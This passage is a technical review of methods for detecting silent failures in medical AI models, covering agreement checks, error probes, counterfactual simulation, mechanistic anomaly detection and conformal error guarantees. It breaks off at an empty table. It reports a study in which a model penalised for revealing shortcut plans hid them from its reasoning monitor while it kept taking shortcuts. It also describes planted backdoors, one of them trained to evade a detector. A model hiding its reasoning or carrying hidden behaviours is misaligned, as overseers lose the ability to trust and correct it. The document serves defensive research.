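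On MedQA, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate for unanimous first-round answers was 17.7% on MMLU-Pro medicine, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA. Disagreement still indicated a higher risk of error, since the error rate on MedQA rose to 58.2% for questions that the system settled in the fourth round.

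Final agreement detects failures with an AUROC of only 0.512 on MedQA, because the system normally stops once agreement is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore built a score from 34 features of the system's log, such as how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority answer still had support. This score reached an AUROC of 0.696. Most of the improvement is due to the weak baseline, because first-round agreement alone scores 0.677 and the entropy of the first eight answers scores 0.681. On MMLU-Pro medicine, the log-based score and the entropy are nearly equal, at 0.704 and 0.703.

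These figures cover all the questions. Vote counts are identical across the unanimous questions, so Wang and colleagues added two checks that don't depend on votes.

The first method compares the reasons behind the answers. If the model has learned the answer, its eight explanations should reach compatible conclusions, whereas a guess may come with a different justification each time. The method extracts the concluding claim from each explanation and estimates the probability that each claim entails each of the others. For each of the 28 pairs, it keeps the lower of the two probabilities, so 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other counts as 0.3. The score is the average over all pairs.

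The second check tests the unanimous answer against counter-evidence. The model writes search queries to find support for other answers, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in view. The prompt includes an instruction to challenge the earlier consensus but does not require a change. The score is the share of new answers that match the original. Across the three main question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right.

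| Signal on unanimous MedQA answers | Failure-detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any count of votes | 0.500 |
| Agreement among reasons | 0.587 |
| Resistance to counter-evidence | 0.642 |
| Both checks together | 0.685 |
| Average token probability | 0.680 |
| Both checks and token probability | 0.730 |

Token probability was misleading on the full set of questions, but here it works almost as well as the two new checks combined, and it takes no extra computation. The counter-evidence check alone takes a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers. Still, the three signals complement one another, as the last row shows.

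Control tests suggest the content of the documents caused the changes. Without documents, the instruction to challenge the consensus changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones. With counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, the majority answer changed in 12.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.6% of those where it had been right. A hospital that treated every change as an alarm would catch 12 of the 100 errors, miss 88, and raise about 23 false alarms.

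The combined score does better with a tuned threshold. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold with Learn-then-Test calibration, a method for bounding the error rate, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

All three models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they behaved differently. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers when given counter-evidence. A larger model would probably make fewer unanimous errors, but the study doesn't show whether counter-evidence would expose the remaining ones. All the questions were multiple choice, so the checks remain untested on the open-ended questions that clinicians ask.

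### Predicting failure from the question

Another approach predicts from the question alone whether the model is likely to fail, so it could in principle warn of an error that appears in every sampled answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social sciences, and one measures how unusual the question is. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers then trained a random forest for each of 15 models to predict wrong answers from these ratings.

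The table compares this method with two alternatives that use the question's text. The scores are AUROCs for predicting success, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the 19 scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
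| Average of word embeddings (numbers representing each word) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Fine-tuning matches the ratings on familiar tasks but falls further behind as the questions become less familiar. The ratings also became less predictive on unfamiliar tasks, especially for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, their AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact values are weak evidence about today's models.

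The questions ranged from easy to very hard, and telling those apart is simpler than ranking the cases in one clinic. A question about a rare disease that looks like a common one also looks ordinary, so the ratings might be low even though the model is likely to be wrong.

Dangerous answers can be concentrated in a few questions. Yesil (2026), in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, summarizes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of the advice that models give parents about children's vision problems and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recommended the right course of action in 477 of 480 answers to standard questions and 339 of 360 answers to more complex ones. Critical safety failures occurred in 8 answers in the first test, all from two groups of prompts, and in 13 answers in the second, all from two basic scenarios.

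Hardly anyone therefore faces a risk close to the overall failure rate of 1.7% in the first test. A predictor based on the question suits this pattern, but four clusters are too few to train one.

### Training that hides a warning

A model's written reasoning can also contain warnings, for example when it reveals that the model is taking a shortcut (here, a way to avoid doing the work of a task, not a misleading feature in the data). In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning. They penalized the first model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to take a shortcut. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but continued to take shortcuts. Someone relying on the reasoning could easily have concluded that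 the model's behavior had improved. Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to a model's reasoning.

Senoglu and colleagues also trained a signal directly, but their method penalized stated confidence for being either too high or too low, so the model gained nothing by hiding doubt. OpenAI's experiment penalized the admission itself. If a model expresses less doubt after retraining, its answers may have improved, or it may only have stopped mentioning problems. Telling which happened requires checking the answers.

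## Internal computation as a warning

A language model can keep using a shortcut that it no longer mentions in its written reasoning. Anyone with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. These may contain signs of a wrong answer that don't appear in the output. Researchers look for such signs in three main ways.

| Method | What developers need in advance | What triggers a warning |
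|---|---|---|
| Error probe | Answers already marked right or wrong | The activations resemble those behind earlier errors |
| Causal variable | A description of the steps that solve the task | An intermediate result doesn't lead to the expected answer |
| Mechanistic anomaly detector | Cases on which they trust the model's processing | The processing differs from that on the trusted cases |

An error probe relies on correlation, so it may use internal values that have no effect on the model's answer. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity inside the network, and altering it changes the output in a predictable way. An anomaly detector doesn't require a description of how the model solves the task, but it can only flag processing that looks unusual.

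### Error probes

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Developers record the model's activations for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight to each activation. The regression then converts the weighted sum of a new answer's activations into a probability that the answer is wrong.

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect errors from a model's activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer. The probes detected errors better than existing methods, but they generalized only to tasks that require similar skills. A probe trained on questions about drug doses might therefore fail on questions about symptoms.

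A probe may also detect nothing specific to the model it monitors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes that read the model's own activations did about as well as probes that read another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Such a probe may mostly measure how hard a question is, which Zhou and colleagues estimated without activations.

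A hospital that already records token probabilities and repeated answers would want to know how much a probe adds. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using cybersecurity questions and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built a failure detector from the question, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then added a probe's score to it.

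On multiple-choice questions, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the original detector also had the model's full response. In another task, the models had to recall catalog codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a made-up code. The probe was a better detector by itself on this task, but adding it raised the AUROC by no more than 0.004. The codes alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

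### Probes on medical models

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector for models that outline tumors on scans. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one input. Some features correspond to things a person can recognize, such as a zone of the prostate. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on features from six layers of the outlining model to predict which outlines would be poor.

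On prostate scans, the model had fewer and weaker active features when its outline failed than when it succeeded. The average difference was more than 1.8 standard deviations. A feature that matched tumor tissue was strongly active in one successful case and almost absent in a failed one. For prostate, pancreatic and brain cancer, the detector outperformed methods based on the model's output.

The tumor feature would presumably also be inactive for a healthy prostate, so inactivity alone can't reveal a missed cancer. The method for correcting outlines also can't restore a tumor that the model missed. It can remove a false alarm, because it only deletes the parts of an outline that the classifier flags as likely errors.

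In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

The 98% is an AUROC and the 45% is a detection rate, so the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues describe between the model's knowledge and its behavior means little. The probe may also have learned to recognize the source of a case. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from Medicaid patients. A rule that labeled every physician-written case a hazard would reach an AUROC of 0.83 without using any medical knowledge.

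A result more relevant to silent failures is that one direction in Qwen's activations separated the hazards it detected from those it missed, with an AUROC of 0.814. Basu and colleagues apparently derived that direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on, so the figure may be too high.

They also tried to correct the errors by changing the models' internal values. Some of these attempts used Steerling-8B, a language model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts.

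| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Recognized hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: fix 20 hazard features at the level seen in recognized hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong push toward the activations of recognized hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Sparse autoencoder training produced 3,695 features statistically associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on which hazards the model recognized. This shows that information can be easy to read from a network but hard to connect to its answer. Probes may still work as alarms, because a warning doesn't require the ability to correct the error.

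### Locating a causal variable

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed that if a model reaches its correct answers through a known sequence of steps, a departure from those steps should signal a likely error. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range, such as $4 to $9.

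Earlier research suggested that language models decide whether a price is within a range by checking whether it is above the lower limit, then whether it is below the upper limit, and answering "yes" if both checks pass. The result of each check is a candidate causal variable.

Huang and colleagues swapped activations between questions to find where the network stores these results. Suppose the range is $4 to $9 and the item costs $2. The answer is "no" because the lower-limit check fails. In another question with the same range, the item costs $6 and both checks pass. If researchers copy the activations that store the lower-limit result from the $6 question into the $2 question, the answer should change to "yes", even though the text still gives the price as $2.

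The swap replaces only the part of the activations that represents the variable:

new activations = (I − QᵀQ) × (activations for $2) + QᵀQ × (activations for $6)

Q contains the directions that represent the variable. Multiplying the activations by QᵀQ keeps the part along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. Training used 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly, and adjusted Q so that as many swaps as possible produced the predicted answer. The best locations were at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower-limit check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper-limit check.

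### Testing a new input

Suppose a new question gives its prices with a £ sign, and the model answers "yes". If it followed the usual steps, both checks must have passed. Huang and colleagues test this with counterfactual simulation. They copy the activations for one check from the new question into verified questions, which the model is known to answer correctly. Three invented examples show the answers they would expect after copying a lower-limit check that passed.

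| Verified question | Original answer | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| $4 to $9, item costs $2 | No | Yes |
| $4 to $9, item costs $6 | Yes | Yes |
| $4 to $9, item costs $12 | No | No |

If the model gives all three expected answers, the score is 1. If its answer to the $2 question remains "no", the score is 0.67, which suggests that the activations from the £ question don't contain a normal lower-limit check. The researchers test the upper-limit check in the same way.

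Using several verified questions separates the effect of the variable from the effect of its surroundings. Write V for the variable's value in the new question, B for the rest of the network's state, which comes from a verified question, and Y for the expected answer. The quantity of interest is the probability of Y given V, averaged over backgrounds:

P(Y | V) = Σ P(Y | V, B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B

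With k verified questions, the estimate is the share of them that produce the expected answer:

score = (verified questions that produce the expected answer) ÷ k

If the model's answer depended on the £ sign, or on anything else outside the variable, the copied activations should often fail to produce the expected answer. Unlike an error probe, the method needs no examples of wrong answers. Its main drawback is that the model has to run again for each verified question.

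### Results on shifted questions

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each in its ordinary form and with two kinds of shift. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. The table gives the failure-detection AUROC for three of the tasks. The confidence score is the average log-probability of the answer's first tokens, and the probe uses the activations at the question's last token.

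| Test | Confidence | Error probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, ordinary | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price ranges, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| A city's country, ordinary | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| A city's country, both example cities in Suriname | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU exam questions, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

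Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifted tests. A probe's score on ordinary inputs can be misleading. In the price task, the probe was the best of the three methods on dollar prices but little better than guessing with a new currency symbol. Temperature scaling was just as fragile. A temperature of 2 raised the confidence score from 0.793 to 0.804 on dollar prices but reduced it to 0.498 with the new symbol.

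The city task shows the same contrast more gradually. Each prompt gave two example cities before asking about a third. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate and confidence had an AUROC of 0.903. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

Counterfactual simulation's AUROC of 0.856 for the new currency symbol depends on software that extracts "yes" or "no" from the model's free-text answer. Without this software, the method compares the first 98 tokens, which also determine the confidence score on this task, and its AUROC falls to 0.624, no better than that of confidence. Its advantage therefore requires knowing both how the model solves the task and how to read its answer.

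Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Which clinical tasks have a known mechanism

Counterfactual simulation did not beat confidence on ordinary MMLU questions, where the known mechanism was very incomplete. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and its questions share only their multiple-choice format. The causal variable was the position of the chosen option, which describes how the model turns a choice into a letter but not how the model works out the law or the algebra. The method could also run on medical exam questions, which have the same format, but it would not examine the medical reasoning.

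A few clinical tasks resemble the price task. Checking whether a patient's potassium level is in the normal range, for example, takes the same two comparisons. But a line of ordinary code can do this reliably, so a hospital has little reason to use a language model for it and then monitor the model's internal steps.

Diagnosis has no comparable list of steps. Doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different combinations of symptoms, images and test results, and a model may combine them in ways that no doctor would. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing medical records could be a middle case. A model could insert references to fields in a patient's structured data instead of writing out the values, and these references follow a fixed pattern that researchers could describe. They have not tested this idea.

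The shifts in these experiments were also unusually convenient because the correct steps stayed the same. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol. A new scanner is a similar shift, but a rare disease can require steps that the model never learned. A failed check might then give a useful warning, unless the model applies its usual steps to the rare case anyway.

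*CRAFT* (2026) starts from the failures instead of the correct steps. It traces groups of components linked to failure in medical models that read both images and text. Adjusting the groups associated with overcommitment lets a model abstain without retraining, but the paper cautions that people would need to validate the thresholds in each clinical setting.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a way to avoid describing the mechanism. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally.

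Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief could replace it with a fake, and the predicted picture would look the same. Christiano proposes finding the normal explanation for the model's predictions on the training data, then checking whether that explanation still applies to a new case. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm even though the output looks ordinary.

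In medicine, the trusted cases might be X-rays of untreated patients, in which software can identify a pneumothorax only from the lung itself. If the software later reported a pneumothorax based on a chest drain instead, the detector should flag that result.

ARC states the problem in terms of a number f(x) that describes the model's output for an input x. On trusted data, f(x) varies around an average. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference between f(x*) and that average is explained by the same reasons that f(x) varies on trusted data. In 2022, ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and warned that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. Later experiments used a statistical comparison to trusted cases instead.

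### "Quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to have two known modes. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and to apply a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group. In one arithmetic task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26.

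Johnston and colleagues trained detectors on easy questions with Alice names, then tested whether the detectors would flag the Bob mode on hard questions with new names from both groups. The detectors used many methods, including the Mahalanobis distance on activations, sparse autoencoder features, and estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors on four tasks.

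| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's poor results occurred because the model never learned to behave differently for Bob, but this doesn't explain its poor results on populations and sentiment, where it did learn the difference. An evaluator who had tested only arithmetic would have greatly overestimated the detectors.

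Combining detectors offered little protection because most activation-based detectors made the same distinctions. The scores of the Mahalanobis and sparse autoencoder detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Detectors that estimated the effect of each part of the network were less similar, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors didn't improve performance.

### Influence functions

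*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence functions instead of activations. An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how a model's behavior on one case depends on another case through the weights they share. If two cases rely on the same mechanism, a small change in the weights should affect both similarly.

Their method works as follows:

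1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model whose weights stay close to the original.
2. Record the loss of each copy on every trusted case.
3. Record its loss on the new case too, treating the original model's answer as correct because the true answer is unknown.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted case, then average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

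An invented example uses four altered copies and one trusted case.

| Altered copy | Loss on trusted case | Loss on new case A | Loss on new case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The losses on case A rise and fall with those on the trusted case, giving a correlation of 1. The correlation for case B is 0, so the method would flag that case.

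Keenan and colleagues mostly tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. They scored each defense on 25 combinations of attack and image data set, with 1 meaning that it blocks every attack without reducing accuracy and 0.5 that it achieves nothing. Their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest score, and a hospital could not find that threshold without examples of the attack.

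The advantage was larger on some language models. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that the researchers trained to give a hostile reply in certain situations.

| Trigger for the hostile reply | Best activation-based detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
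| A fixed tag, with training to hide the backdoor from a detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per case on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. A hospital could probably wait 26 seconds for a difficult diagnosis. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every case and theirs only on the cases it flags, but this would miss any anomaly that the fast detector doesn't flag.

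The results were weaker on unfamiliar inputs, which resemble clinical edge cases more than backdoors do. On small photographs that resembled the training classes, the version that judges each case as it arrives detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.880 for softmax confidence and 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour distance. A version that compares all the test cases with one another did better on clearly different images, but a clinic usually needs a warning before it has data from hundreds of later patients.

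The method may do less well on ordinary mistakes than on backdoors. Keenan and colleagues argue that it works on backdoors because a backdoor has to depend on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal cases. Otherwise, the backdoor would reduce normal accuracy, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A missed fracture may instead depend on the same weights as the fractures that the model finds.

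### Unusual processing and wrong answers

A detector can identify anomalies well and still be poor at detecting failures. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that a model may process a strange input normally or a harmless one abnormally. In either case, the model's answer may be right or wrong.

The quirky models show that unusual processing can produce correct answers. EleutherAI's *mad research update* notes that Bob's rule is sometimes right. For example, both Bob's rule and the correct rule reject 12 + 14 = 50. Johnston and colleagues measured detection separately for questions where the two rules agree and where they disagree. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the rules agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. For Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. The detector was at least as good at flagging Bob's processing when the answer was right, and each of those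 flags would be a false alarm for someone trying to catch wrong answers.

Such an alarm could still be useful to a developer. Software that detects a pneumothorax by recognizing the chest drain may be right about a treated patient but miss the condition in an untreated one. The alarm is harder to interpret for a clinician deciding what to do for the current patient.

Errors can also come from normal processing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides language models' factual errors into two groups. Some errors draw on real associations with the subject of the question, such as giving the city where a person worked as their birthplace. The activations behind these errors largely overlapped with those behind true answers, and standard detectors failed to tell the two apart. Errors without such a basis formed distinct clusters that were easier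 to detect.

In medicine, the errors that resemble true answers are probably more dangerous. A model that confuses a rare disease with a common one may recall accurate facts about the common disease and apply them as usual. For a similar reason, an internal detector could miss the model's errors on the malignant skin lesions that resembled benign ones.

Counterfactual simulation can also miss a wrong intermediate result, because it only tests whether the model used its intermediate results in the normal way. In the price task, suppose the range is £4 to £9 and the model misreads a price of £3 as £8. It concludes that both checks pass and answers "yes". The stored result of each check agrees with that answer, so copying it into verified questions should produce the expected answers.

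Trusted cases can hide errors too. If a hospital's trusted X-rays include patients with chest drains, a model's reliance on the drain is treated as normal processing. Keenan and colleagues tested a version of this by adding backdoored images to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of their standard score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a variant that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A shortcut present in most of the trusted cases would presumably be much harder to detect.

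### Readable features

When a person can recognize what an internal feature responds to, developers can check whether the feature is a shortcut before anyone uses the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes such an audit of sparse autoencoder features, with training data in which every patient with a pneumothorax also has a chest drain. A language model looks at X-rays with the areas highlighted where one feature is most active, and judges whether the highlighted structure is a misleading cue, such as a drain, an electrode or text on the image.

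Knowing what a feature responds to doesn't show whether it has the right value for a particular patient. A feature that responds to fractures may stay inactive on a subtle one, and a developer couldn't tell this from the feature's label. Developers would still have to alter the feature to learn whether it affects the answer, and count errors on cases with known answers to learn whether it predicts errors. The most useful features may also be hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that some of the features that best predicted failed tumor outlines had no meaning a person could recognize.

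## Error guarantees and the shortage of rare cases

An abstention threshold may do well on a few hundred test cases by luck. Statistical methods can account for that luck and give a rule with a stated error limit. They work with any score, including softmax confidence, a distance or the output of an internal detector.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or list of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Papers call this probability "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the share of cases a system answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The standard method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

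1. Split the patients with known outcomes into two groups.
2. Train a model of any kind on the first group.
3. Predict the outcome of each patient in the second group (the calibration cases) and record the size of each error.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a hit rate of 95% with n calibration cases, take the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

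With 99 calibration patients, the required position in the sorted list of errors is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the doctor reports a range of 6 to 18 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the first 95. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the required position is past the end of the list, so the range is infinitely wide.

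For a diagnosis, the error in step 3 can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct disease. The new patient's list then includes every disease whose error is at or below the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and a classifier gives an X-ray a 70.5% probability of pneumonia, 25.9% of heart failure and 3.5% of neither. The errors are 0.295, 0.741 and 0.965, so the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

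A long list of diseases is a sign of doubt. The 95% applies to all lists together, and long lists may be right more often than short ones, so a list with one disease may be right less than 95% of the time. A system that can abstain needs a limit on the errors among the cases it answers.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide such a limit by treating each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test:

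1. Choose an error limit, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, such as 5%. List the thresholds to try.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases that the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were 10%.
4. Accept a threshold if that probability is low enough. The simplest rule divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so with five thresholds each has to reach 0.01.

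The probability of at most e errors in n answered cases comes from the binomial distribution:

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to e

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For 3 errors in 100 cases, the four terms add up to about 0.008, which passes. The table shows this threshold with four other invented ones.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Binomial probability | Passes at 0.01 |
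|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0.015 | No |
| 90% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.008 | Yes |
| 80% | 200 | 12 | 6% | 0.032 | No |
| 70% | 300 | 21 | 7% | 0.046 | No |
| 60% | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 0.41 | No |

The strictest threshold fails despite having no errors, because 40 cases are too few to rule out a 10% error rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less wasteful rule. The developer fixes the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration cases, tests each at the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. When the thresholds in the table are tested from strictest to loosest, the first four pass, so the system can answer 300 of the cases instead of 100. This rule can end up accepting no thresholds if the first one leaves too few answered cases. With only 20, even a perfect record would give a probability of 0.12, and the test would stop there. In their experiment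 on abstention, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that left fewer than 25 answered cases.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model or its confidence score is. A bad score leads the system to answer fewer cases, or none. The 5% chance that the guarantee fails comes from the draw of the calibration cases, so a hospital with an unlucky draw would use a bad threshold for every later patient.

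### What the guarantee averages over

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat sicker patients, the error rate can exceed the limit, and neither method gives a warning.

Even without any change, the limit applies only to the average error rate. The model that handles 9,900 common cases and 100 unusual ones has an overall error rate of 3.37%. With enough calibration cases, it would easily pass a 5% limit while answering every case, yet it is wrong for about 40% of the unusual patients.

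Barber and colleagues describe the same problem for the blood-pressure ranges. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could miss the true value for all of them, contain it for everyone else, and still meet the target hit rate of 95%.

### Why no method can cover every individual

Ideally, a method's predicted ranges would have a 95% chance of containing the true value for each patient, given that patient's age, history and test results. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result as follows. A method with this guarantee would give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient whose exact combination of measurements has zero probability of recurring.

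Continuous measurements such as weight make nearly every patient unique, so the calibration data almost never contain an exact match for a new patient. Without further assumptions, the data can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at that patient's exact measurements. In practice, doctors assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, but a rare disease can violate that assumption.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, a 95% hit rate within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A 99.5% hit rate overall is enough to meet it, because even if all the misses fell on one such subgroup, they would affect at most 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this crude approach, because the guarantee covers every conceivable subgroup, including arbitrary collections of unrelated patients.

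The crude method needs many calibration cases to cover edge cases. Protecting every subgroup that makes up 1% of patients requires an overall hit rate of 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration cases. With exactly 1,999, the largest error among them sets the width of everyone's range.

### Guarantees for groups and known shifts

The proofs do not rule out guarantees for groups chosen in advance. A hospital can calibrate separately for children, for example, or for each scanner. Barber and colleagues modified split conformal prediction so that its guarantee holds within groups of similar patients, such as everyone within a certain distance of the new patient. They showed that the ranges have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex. Wang and colleagues found no single threshold that passed Learn-then-Test for all their medical questions, but by grouping the questions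 they could certify one for those on which all eight answers agreed.

Each group needs its own calibration cases, so subgroups that nobody has identified get no protection. Untreated patients without a chest drain would have been such a subgroup before a radiologist noticed the pattern.

If the mix of patients changes in a known way, a developer can reweight the calibration cases to match. Suppose a model made 20 errors on 100 patients over 80 and 27 errors on 900 younger ones, for an overall error rate of 4.7%. At another hospital, 40% of patients are over 80. Each older calibration patient then gets a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of 2/3, which gives an expected error rate of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3% = 9.8%. This works only if the model is as accurate within each age group at the new hospital as at the old one. It also can't help with a disease or scanner that is absent from the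 calibration cases, because there are no examples to reweight.

Recent methods offer guarantees that fall between one that holds on average and one that holds for each patient. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) limits the average across patients of the miss rate raised to a power, using a relaxed form of each patient's miss rate. With a power of 2, the average is 0.05 if one patient in twenty always gets a wrong range and the others never do, but 0.0025 if every patient has the same 5% risk. The limit therefore discourages concentrating the misses on a few patients, but it does not guarantee a low miss rate for any particular patient.

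### How many cases a rare failure takes

Guarantees for a group of edge cases run into a simple shortage of data. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed and the average number of ordinary cases a hospital would have to screen to find enough edge cases for those tests.

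| Failure rate to rule out | Edge cases to test | Cases to screen if 1 in 100 is an edge case | Cases to screen if 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
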